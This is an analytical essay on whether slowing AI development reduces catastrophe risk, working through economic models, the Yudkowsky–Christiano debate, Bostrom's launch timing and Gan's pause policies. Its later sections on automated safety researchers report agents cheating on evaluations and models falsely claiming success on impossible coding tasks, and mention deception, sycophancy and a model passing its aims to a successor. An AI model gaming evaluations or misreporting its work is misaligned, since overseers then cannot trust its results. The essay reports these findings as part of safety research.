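The December 2025 version reaches the same general conclusion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, in a passage quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), that this trade-off can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that the rate "remains positive" as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes this as support for the view that slowing progress usually makes disaster more likely, but that view doesn't follow from the quoted result. In the example above, someone progressing at the 10-month pace would reduce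 the risk by slowing to the 20-month pace, even though the safest pace is well above zero. To know whether to speed up or slow down, we would need to know whether our current pace is above or below the safest one.

### Safety on a fixed calendar

The clearest counterexample to the argument for speed comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves. It is the case from the previous section in which safeguards improve on a fixed timetable:

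hazard = A × (1 + t)^(−2).

The second factor might represent laws, institutions and protective tools that develop at their own speed. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, a larger k means faster growth, and the cumulative hazard is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. When technology stands still (k = 0), the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. At k = 0.5, the hazard is 2 and the chance is 14 percent. At k = 1 or more, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

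In this counterexample, stagnation is the safest of these options because safety keeps improving while technology stands still, so each delay means better protection at the next level of technology. Stagnation is fatal in the same authors' simple model because nothing improves during it, and waiting only adds exposure.

In the illustrative model, slower progress can both prolong state risk and allow more safety research. Suppose the rise in capability takes 36 months instead of 18, but safety research keeps its original monthly speed. Safety knowledge per unit of capability doubles, to r = 2, and the probability of catastrophe is 81 percent, compared with 84 percent on the faster schedule. The extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the additional 18 months of state risk raise it. If state risk were above about 0.095 a month, the faster schedule would be safer.

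Faster AI progress is an unbalanced acceleration, because a laboratory can double its computing power and research speed without making legislatures pass laws sooner or helping the public understand the technology faster. The wealth effect may also need time. With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, people would become only about 3 percent richer over an 18-month takeoff. AI might make the economy grow much faster, but governments would still have to turn the new wealth into protection before the most dangerous systems arrived. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the fall in risk could also be prevented if countries or companies fail to coordinate, or if transformative AI has its values locked in before society recognises the danger.

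Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result holds only for a balanced acceleration, and that slowing dangerous technologies while supporting protective ones may well be better than changing the speed of everything. Their main reply is that policy does not follow a fixed schedule. If governments choose safety measures in response to technology, faster progress brings stricter measures sooner. They argue that slowing down would reduce total risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh this benefit. They add that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

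How much this reply helps depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If governments take five years to respond to a new danger, the lag hardly matters in a simulation that runs for centuries. In an 18-month takeoff, the same lag would outlast the whole dangerous period, so safety policy would barely change during it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future. Their argument weakens the case for a general acceleration now, though policy may still improve.

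### Ending other dangers sooner

Faster AI progress might also reduce risks unrelated to AI, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Safe advanced AI could help prevent them, so the dangerous period would be the time before it arrives, and faster progress would shorten that period.

Under the assumptions of Nick Beckstead's early Open Philanthropy model, described in the previous section, each year of waiting for safe AI adds 0.16 percentage points of extinction risk from other causes, and ten years add 1.65.

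Whether speeding up is worthwhile depends on how much safety research would have achieved in the lost years. Beckstead imagines someone who thinks twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 percent to 2.5. Each year of research then lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points on average, which is less than the 0.16 points that each year of waiting adds, so speeding up is slightly safer overall. If about fifteen years of research were enough to halve the risk, the two effects would roughly cancel out, and if five were enough, waiting would be much safer.

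Beckstead listed several reasons to distrust the calculation. Other risks will not be spread evenly over the century, and some may depend on technologies that do not exist yet. If advanced AI were due in 2050 and molecular manufacturing in 2060, speeding up AI would not reduce the danger from molecular manufacturing. Safe AI might also leave some risks in place, since nuclear weapons would still be destructive. Natural disasters add very little to the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year, far below the survey's figures for human-made dangers.

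The result depends most on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else. The table gives Open Philanthropy's figures for how much the risk from AI would have to rise, as a percentage of its original value, to cancel the benefit of getting AI sooner.

| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | 1 year sooner | 5 years sooner | 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 12% | 59% | 118% |
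| About a third as large (the survey) | 3.3% | 16% | 33% |
| Equal | 1.2% | 5.9% | 12% |
| Ten times as large | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Accepting a large increase in AI risk to end other dangers can make sense to someone who thinks AI is a minor danger among many. But someone who thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as all the others combined should not speed it up by a decade if doing so would raise AI risk by even 2 percent of its original value.

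## Does safety work need time that compute cannot replace?

If some safety work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, slower capability progress leaves more time for it before each new generation of AI arrives. Yudkowsky's 2013 post on economic growth contains an early version of this argument, and the debate is still about its assumptions.

### The serial-research argument

Yudkowsky expected the long-term outcome to depend on whether friendly or unfriendly AI came first. He thought the most likely obstacle to friendly AI was the amount of research that people would have to do in sequence. They would need a theory of how a system could keep improving itself without changing its aims, and each insight would build on earlier ones. If a theory has ten steps that must be done in order, and each takes six months, the theory takes five years no matter how many teams work on it.

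He thought unfriendly AI would be easier than friendly AI to cobble together from many separate pieces, which many people can work on at the same time. He also expected unfriendly AI to gain more from raw computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, but it doesn't add years, so on these assumptions it speeds up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI.

Yudkowsky said he would therefore prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He argued that a richer world would spend more on safety but also more on AI in general, and that most AI work was pushing towards unfriendly AI. He wanted to know whether well-meaning people should take or avoid chances to increase economic growth. He wasn't recommending a campaign against growth, which he thought would have little effect.

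Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post that the argument needs five claims to be true together:

- The most important influence on future welfare is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
- This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- What makes this theory harder than building unfriendly AI is mainly that the research is serial.
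- A 1 percent boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI work is.

Christiano thought nobody could defend giving any of these a probability above one half, and he put the probability of all five being true below 1 percent. Even if they were all true, he expected the harm from growth to be small. He thought growth was probably good overall, because it speeds up wars and accidents less than it speeds up education, science and most other things people are trying to do.

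Yudkowsky objected that almost anything looks improbable once someone divides one route to it into a long list of requirements. He saw no reason the date should matter, and he treated the two claims about theory as one. For the three remaining claims, the lowest odds he gave were 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour. If the claims are independent, those odds imply about a 50 percent chance that all three are true. But he admitted that the debate had made him doubt his conclusion.

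Christiano's point about the size of the effect is strong when applied to a slightly faster world economy, because only a small part of any extra growth reaches AI research. It is much weaker against a policy that directly halves the speed of frontier AI development. Yudkowsky's argument, however, assumed that safety research was a search for a deep theory. Much current safety work consists of experiments on existing models, which are easier to do in parallel than that kind of theoretical work.

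Katja Grace responded in her own post that economic growth should make work less parallel, and that it is more like giving everyone more hours in the day than like speeding up time. If the economy becomes more productive and the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, with fewer handovers to newcomers who have to start from scratch.

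Grace's reply shows that growth doesn't necessarily favour parallel work, but it doesn't show that growth favours safety. If all researchers work twice as fast, unfriendly AI also arrives in half the time, so safety researchers have time for the same number of steps as before. The remaining benefit is that fewer projects pass from one researcher to another. For AI systems, the effect depends on what a laboratory's money buys. Faster chips let a model take more steps in a day, as in Grace's account, whereas more chips mostly let the laboratory run more copies at once.

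Other commenters questioned whether safety is the more serial field. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people divide up work that would otherwise be done in sequence. Another argued that chip research was so well funded that it had probably used up the gains from adding people, while friendly AI research had not.

### Unequal responses to compute

The claim that capability work parallelizes better means, in the equations used earlier, that η, the response of safety research to compute, is smaller than ε, the response of capability research. If ε is 0.5 and η is 0.25, a laboratory that gets sixteen times the compute without changing its split does capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. Each gain in capability then comes with half as much new safety knowledge, and the probability of catastrophe in the illustrative model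 with step risk only rises from 72 to 79 percent. If η is above ε, the extra compute lowers the risk.

| Response of safety research (η) | Speed of safety research with 16 times the compute | Safety knowledge per unit of capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 times | half as much | 79% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | unchanged | 72% |
| 0.75 | 8 times | twice as much | 58% |

With η at 0.25, the laboratory would struggle to make up the difference by giving safety a larger share of compute. Making safety research four times as fast would take 256 times the original safety compute. Total compute has grown only sixteenfold, so safety's share would have to rise from 5 to 80 percent, which is impossible while capability research keeps its 50 percent. The laboratory could instead cut the capability share to 12.5 percent. Both kinds of research would then run at twice their original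 speed, and the risk would return to 72 percent.

Yudkowsky's argument combines this weak response to compute with a dependence on calendar time. More chips still speed up work that responds weakly to compute, but they don't speed up work that depends on calendar time.

The exponents may also change as AI improves. Economists often assume a fixed penalty for dividing research among more people, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. In an Epoch AI discussion of the economics of AI, one speaker argued that this assumption could be too pessimistic for AI, since extra compute can create one larger, integrated mind instead of several separate workers. That could help with problems that are hard to divide, but it would help capability research too, so it wouldn't necessarily bring η and ε closer together.

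At the extreme, compute could replace human labour wherever labour limits progress. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As compute expands, the economy automates every task essential to continued growth, and output becomes proportional to compute and labour. If both kinds of AI research behaved like this, ε and η would no longer differ, since both would be 1. This is a theoretical result about the long run, and it doesn't measure how well compute replaces researchers today.

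### Work that depends on the calendar

Human review is the most obvious candidate. A laboratory can run thousands of experiments overnight, but people still need time to read the results and decide what they mean. AI systems can summarise results, check code and point reviewers to likely mistakes. They can take over the final judgement only if people have good reason to trust them, and establishing whether they do is itself a safety problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if AI systems that do research are trained to win human approval, the errors that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

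Experiments can also take a long time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied failures that AI agents could try to fix with about 30 minutes of training. They expect that harder failures will appear only when models work on their own for days, and that researchers may therefore need many long runs to observe them reliably. In 18 months, a team can run about 26,000 half-hour experiments one after another, but only about 180 three-day ones. More chips let the team run many long experiments at once, but the team must still wait three days for results before designing the next round.

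Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain. They suggest training AI systems to predict which experiments will work and finding quick tests that predict the results of slow ones. Faster chips would help too, because a task that takes a model three days would take half as long if the model ran twice as fast. Capability research also involves long experiments, since training a large model can take months. Long experiments therefore make slower progress safer only if they hold back safety research more than capability research.

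Developers also learn from watching how people use their systems. Even rare failures can show up quickly in a widely used system, since a failure that occurs once in a million conversations should turn up about once a day in one that has a million conversations a day. But some problems develop slowly, such as when users come to rely on bad advice or attackers learn to get around safeguards. AI could simulate years of use in a few days, though the simulation might leave out whatever its designers failed to imagine. For the most dangerous systems, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, developers can't release a model where it could do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves. They have to rely on evidence from weaker systems, and slower progress gives them more time to study each one.

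Laws and institutions are probably the hardest to speed up. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that restraint is harder than technical research to advance with large amounts of AI labour because it depends on the decisions of people and institutions. AI could still help by improving the technology for monitoring data centres. It could also draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would need time to negotiate it and find out whether the other parties were complying.

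Suppose that such calendar-bound work adds 0.05 units to safety knowledge each month, on top of the 1 unit that comes with the full rise in capability. These numbers are again invented, and this example assumes no state risk. If the rise takes 18 months, this work adds 0.9 units, for a total of 1.9 and a 59 percent probability of catastrophe. If it takes 36 months, the work adds 1.8 units, for a total of 2.8 and a 49 percent probability.

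The slower schedule helps less if AI can do the calendar-bound work. The table's assumptions are that AI does this work at a rate that rises and falls with the pace of capability research, and that the total over 18 months stays at 0.9.

| Share of calendar-bound work that AI takes over | Probability of catastrophe over 18 months | Over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 49% |
| Half | 59% | 54% |
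| All | 59% | 59% |

If AI takes over all of this work, the pace no longer matters in this model. So the case for slowing down depends on what AI systems can do during takeoff, which may differ greatly from what they can do today.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Several studies in 2026 tested whether AI agents can do safety research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The agent needed little human help and did better than simpler automated methods.

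In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment, since there are more promising directions than people to pursue them.

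*Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a second-hand account, reports that nine agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap on this problem in five days, while two human experts closed 23 percent in seven. The agents cost $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour, which implies about 800 hours of work. One person working 40 hours a week would take about 20 weeks to work that many hours.

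Chen and colleagues ran a broader test in August, covering ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and tested the result on three to five benchmarks. It then used the results to propose another method.

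The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

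Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave each up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the team then implemented. For all seven failures that the humans worked on, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck.

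The study is still good evidence that AI labour can replace human labour on some safety problems. In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If such agents can do most safety research, the number of people in the field will matter much less than it did in 2013.

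Chen and colleagues did not vary compute in a way that would reveal η, so their results do not show how much more progress a laboratory would get from doubling its safety compute. They found that agents working on the same failure tended to settle on the same approach. On sycophancy, for instance, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. Extra copies of the agents might therefore add little, although scores kept rising without any increase in the variety of ideas.

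In one run on sycophancy, the researchers stopped the agents from reading each other's results, and the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. This suggests that the agents do better when they can build on one another's work, but the researchers ran each version only once.

Chen and colleagues also tested a situation closer to takeoff, when one generation of AI might help align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65 percent. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures, so the result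 doesn't mean that Sonnet nearly matched Anthropic's alignment work as a whole.

### What these results can't show about stronger systems

The agents succeeded on problems where a score measured their progress. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research contains many tasks that have no such score and that people also tend to misjudge. They call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". One example is deciding what a model's good behaviour in tests implies about its behaviour when it has real power. Capability research has fewer problems of this kind, which is a reason to expect η to be below ε.

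AI agents could undermine safety work by mistake, without trying to sabotage it. If each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe, an honest but mistaken agent could produce a convincing assessment that leads people to release a dangerous model. Human reviewers might not think to look for some of these mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

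Studies by similar agents may also share the same errors. Suppose the errors in any two experiments have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard statistical formula, averaging ten such experiments is about as informative as averaging 3.6 independent ones, and averaging a thousand is about as informative as averaging five. Extra compute can produce the other 990 experiments quickly, but they add little unless they use different methods or assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will treat such evidence as more independent than it is and become too confident that a system is safe.

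Agents already show signs of unreliable work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Agents can behave worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

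Science often corrects its mistakes over time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes about advanced AI, since the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

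This is a reason to doubt that compute alone will make AI safe, but it doesn't show that slowing down would. Another year of studies with the same blind spots would add little. Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train and supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. Extra time would help if researchers used it to develop these methods, or to test their conclusions on weaker systems before relying on them for stronger ones.

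### Time when AI does most of the work

Carlsmith thinks time will matter even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research. At each stage of development, people need to learn how to make the next generation safe before they build it. He considers automated research very important because human researchers are few and slow, but automated researchers also need enough time to finish their work.

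Part of this argument fits the view that only the split matters. The restraint Carlsmith has in mind slows capability research but lets safety research continue, and he wants any agreement to leave enough compute for automated alignment work. Such a policy changes the relative speed of the two kinds of research as well as the pace of AI progress.

Calendar time matters in its own right if automated research fails or people can't trust it. Carlsmith expects that harder versions of the alignment problem would take human researchers a very long time. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose halting AI development and first creating people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the biological techniques and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at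 the speed of a biological brain.

Copying human brains into computers could remove that last delay, because the copies could run faster than people and in large numbers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this technology, so a much larger effort could bring it closer. AI could speed up the work further, but scientists would still need to run slow physical experiments. Carlsmith expects brain copying to take longer than creating capable automated alignment researchers, and he thinks the chance of making those researchers safe is high enough to justify concentrating on them.

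## When does a month of delay lower total risk?

Slower progress keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, but it also gives people more time for safety work that they can't hurry. In the illustrative model from the earlier sections, these two effects almost cancel. With a step risk of 2, a state risk of 0.05 a month and 0.05 units of calendar-bound safety knowledge a month, the cumulative hazard of a rise in capability that takes T months is

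H = (2 + 0.05 × T) × (1 − e^(−r)) / r, where r = 1 + 0.05 × T.

Lengthening the schedule from 18 to 36 months raises the first factor in the formula, the unprotected danger, from 2.9 to 3.8. It lowers the rest of the formula, the fraction of danger that safety knowledge fails to remove, from 0.45 to 0.34. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls only from 73 to 72 percent.

This near-tie is an accident of the invented numbers. A different state risk tips the balance one way or the other:

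| State risk per month | Rise takes 18 months | Rise takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 85% |

### A test for one more month

Delay can leave total risk unchanged over a whole schedule even if it lowers risk at some points and raises it at others, so it is more informative to look at one month at a time. Suppose a laboratory stops capability research for a month and then resumes its original plan. Let A be the cumulative hazard remaining when it stops, m the safety knowledge it gains during the month, and w the hazard during the pause.

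Waiting adds w to the total. The new knowledge multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), which removes about m × A when m is small. The month therefore lowers total risk if

m × A > w.

In the 18-month version of the illustration, A is 1.30 at the start. If only the calendar-bound work continues during the pause, m is 0.05, so a month of waiting removes about 0.065 of risk and adds 0.05. Halfway through, A has fallen to 0.36, and a month of waiting removes 0.018 and adds 0.019, which slightly raises total risk. If the laboratory's other safety research also continued at its usual speed, m would be about twice as large, and waiting would still lower total risk at the halfway point.

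Longer pauses follow the same rule as long as m stays constant. The hazard of waiting shrinks as knowledge builds up, and Gan shows that a pause of δ months changes the cumulative hazard by exactly

−n × (m × A − w), where n = (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m.

Since n is always positive, a longer pause from the same point helps whenever the first month does. In reality, researchers would probably solve the easiest problems first, so m would fall during a long pause and eventually another month would not be worthwhile.

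### Waiting to launch superintelligence

Gan credits this comparison of safety with exposure to Bostrom and to Damon Binder, who published a simple version in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Binder's model weighs the background danger that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off danger of launching a superintelligent system. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the background hazard rate.

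For example, suppose the chance that a launch ends in disaster falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, while other dangers carry an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Once the launch risk reaches about 1 percent, another year of safety work removes only 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the risk added by waiting. Under Binder's rule, that is the time to launch. If the background hazard were 1 percent a year, the threshold would be a launch risk of about 9 percent. A government that fears for its own survival may therefore be willing to launch a system that humanity as a whole should keep working on. If the background hazard never falls, even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting forever.

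Bostrom bases his own conclusions on what timing would be best for people who are alive now, and sets aside future generations. He therefore counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, as a harm of waiting. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 if it succeeded, because medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these numbers, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

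That comparison leaves out the option of launching later. When Bostrom adds it and lets safety work reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but useful progress. Very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to accept, while very slow progress means that waiting gains too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime. In his model, waiting much longer or never launching is best only when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

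The answer depends heavily on what counts as a loss. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year. If that is the hazard of waiting, and the rate of safety progress is the same 10 percent, the acceptable launch risk under Binder's rule is 20 percent instead of 1 percent. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would use the much smaller extinction hazard, and so would wait longer.

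Bostrom also expects m to change over time. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers can only study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate, and very little after that. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

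A month of delay can also provide information. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and developers run a new test each time safety work has cut its risk by a fifth. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Developers still do better if they launch early when the system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing than if they fix a launch date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

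The test leaves out ways in which a pause could backfire. Bostrom's list of these includes work moving to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. It also includes an early pause that seems pointless afterwards and makes people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good. Any danger that a pause creates in these ways must be added to w, so the month has to remove more hazard to be worthwhile.

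### Gan's four equations

In the models of Binder and Bostrom, the danger of waiting comes mostly from sources other than the new AI system. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan applies the same test to a period when the AI systems already in use are dangerous. The working paper has not been reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, and says he checked all of its output.

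The first equation describes compute, which grows at a constant rate whatever the laboratory or its regulator does:

K = K₀ × e^(Gt).

In the scenario, it doubles every six months.

The second is the earlier equation for capability, with ε set to 1/2:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^(1/2).

Over an 18-month takeoff, compute grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast. Better models speed it up another tenfold, for a total of about 28-fold. Because research keeps accelerating, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to cover the rest.

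Safety knowledge follows a different rule:

dS/dt = σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × (s/0.05)^(1/2)].

Here σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research produces at the usual 5 percent share of compute. The first 0.5 stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The second term grows with the safety share s, but with diminishing returns. Moving the research compute to safety raises its share to 55 percent and multiplies learning by 2.16. Devoting all compute to safety multiplies it by 2.74. If safety gets no compute, learning continues at half its usual speed. The equation does not include total compute K.

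The fourth equation gives the hazard, (h + k × pace) × e^(−S), where h and k both rise steeply as capability grows. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end, despite what the laboratory has learned by then. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

### Fitting the model to a 40 percent risk

Gan takes three numbers from the AI Futures Project's example: an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent risk at full speed, and a risk of around 40 percent under a safety regime. Under this regime, independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap it.

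The length of the takeoff determines the speed of research, and the 75 percent determines the size of the hazard. To use the 40 percent, Gan models the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stands still and safety research keeps its usual share. Development then follows the same path as it would have at full speed. A 40 percent risk requires a σ of 0.0861, which means that each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

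At full speed, the cumulative hazard is 1.386. Pausing for a year at the first models of the takeoff adds only 0.018, because their state risk is low, starting at 0.00235 a month and falling as knowledge grows. The year also produces 12 × 0.0861 = 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies the later hazard by 0.356 and cuts it from 1.386 to 0.493. The total hazard with the pause is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

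The 40 percent was an input that the AI Futures Project guessed, so it isn't evidence that a year's pause would have this effect. With a guess of 60 percent, the same calculation would have given safety research a value of 3.6 percent of later hazard a month, less than half the value it gave with 40 percent.

A pause is also a doubtful stand-in for the regime. The AI Futures Project expected the regime to reduce risk partly by means other than delay. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, and companies might choose safer but more expensive designs. The Project also wanted most of the slowdown to come late in takeoff. Gan treats the regime as a year of extra research, so he attributes the benefit of all these measures to time. If they account for much of the fall to 40 percent, his value for σ is too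 high.

With the fitted numbers, the test for one more month gives these results along the full-speed path:

| When the month is taken | Hazard still to come | Removed by a month of safety research | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 |
| Month 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 |

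Delay stops helping at month 15.9. By then the current AI system is dangerous to keep running, and there is less future danger for safety research to reduce. At the start, a month's delay would do harm only if the hazard of waiting were about fifty times higher or safety research were about fifty times less productive. The direction of an early pause's effect is therefore much more robust in the model than its size, although this depends on Gan's assumption that the first systems of the takeoff carry little danger.

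### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise two things without knowing how productive safety research will be. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, which he sets at 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents the lead over a foreign rival. The AI Futures Project thought such a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

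Without any safety knowledge, the final model of the takeoff would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. That risk must halve 5.8 times to fall under the ceiling. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 months of safety research. It has 30 months, 18 for the takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, even devoting all compute to it for 30 months is too little, and no policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay.

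This minimum is generous, because a laboratory that spends all its compute on safety never develops anything. Gan therefore tests a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the laboratory spends all its compute on safety research and its capabilities do not advance. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, one year later.

Because compute grows during the pause, capability research needs a smaller share of it in this second phase. After a year, the laboratory has four times as much compute, so 12.5 percent of it equals the 50 percent that capability research would have used a year earlier. The laboratory can reproduce its original progress with that share and use the other 87.5 percent for safety, so it learns almost as fast in this phase as it did during the pause. The share that capability research needs halves with every six months of waiting.

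If all spare compute goes to safety, both of the policy's promises hold as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at exactly that productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value. Gan compares the 8 percent with 75 percent at full speed, but the 75 percent assumes the fitted productivity. Full speed would also be more dangerous if safety research were less productive, with a 94 percent probability of catastrophe at half the fitted value.

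Much of the loss falls on customers. They receive no services until the takeoff ends at month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss looks small because compute keeps growing, so most of the value arrives after services resume. At full speed, customers would get nearly 14 times as much value in five years as in two. The estimate does not account for the possibility that a catastrophe would end the services.

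If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted value implies, the policy of this kind that takes the least value from customers would be less severe. The laboratory would learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The risk would be 8 percent. Customers would lose 4 percent of their value over five years, but still about half of their value over two years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, even if the research became no more productive.

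A ceiling on monthly hazard does little to guarantee low total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months produces a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The policy of learning first has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan also simulates a laboratory that slows down only when it reaches the monthly ceiling, and then moves the freed compute to safety research. At the fitted productivity, the laboratory uses the full year of delay, but the risk is still 64.5 percent because most of the delay comes when waiting is dangerous. If safety research is half as productive, and the hazards are adjusted to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the laboratory delays for 25 months and the risk rises to 82 percent. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it delays for 52 months and the risk is 95 percent. The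 laboratory stays within the monthly ceiling by running dangerous systems for much longer.

### How safety learning depends on compute

Because total compute is missing from the equation for safety knowledge, Gan's model makes pace matter by assumption.

If a laboratory had only a quarter of the chips at every date but divided them in the same way, capability research would run at half speed for any given date and model. Takeoff would last 26.6 months instead of 18. It would not double to 36 months because compute would still be growing. Gan does not report this case, but his formulas give the result in the first row of the table. In the second row, his hazards are unchanged, but safety research slows with compute exactly as capability research does, so the laboratory knows as much about safety at each level of capability as it would have at full speed.

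| How safety research responds to compute | All chips, 18 months | A quarter of the chips, 26.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Only its share matters, as in Gan's baseline | 75% | 55% |
| It slows as much as capability research | 75% | 79% |

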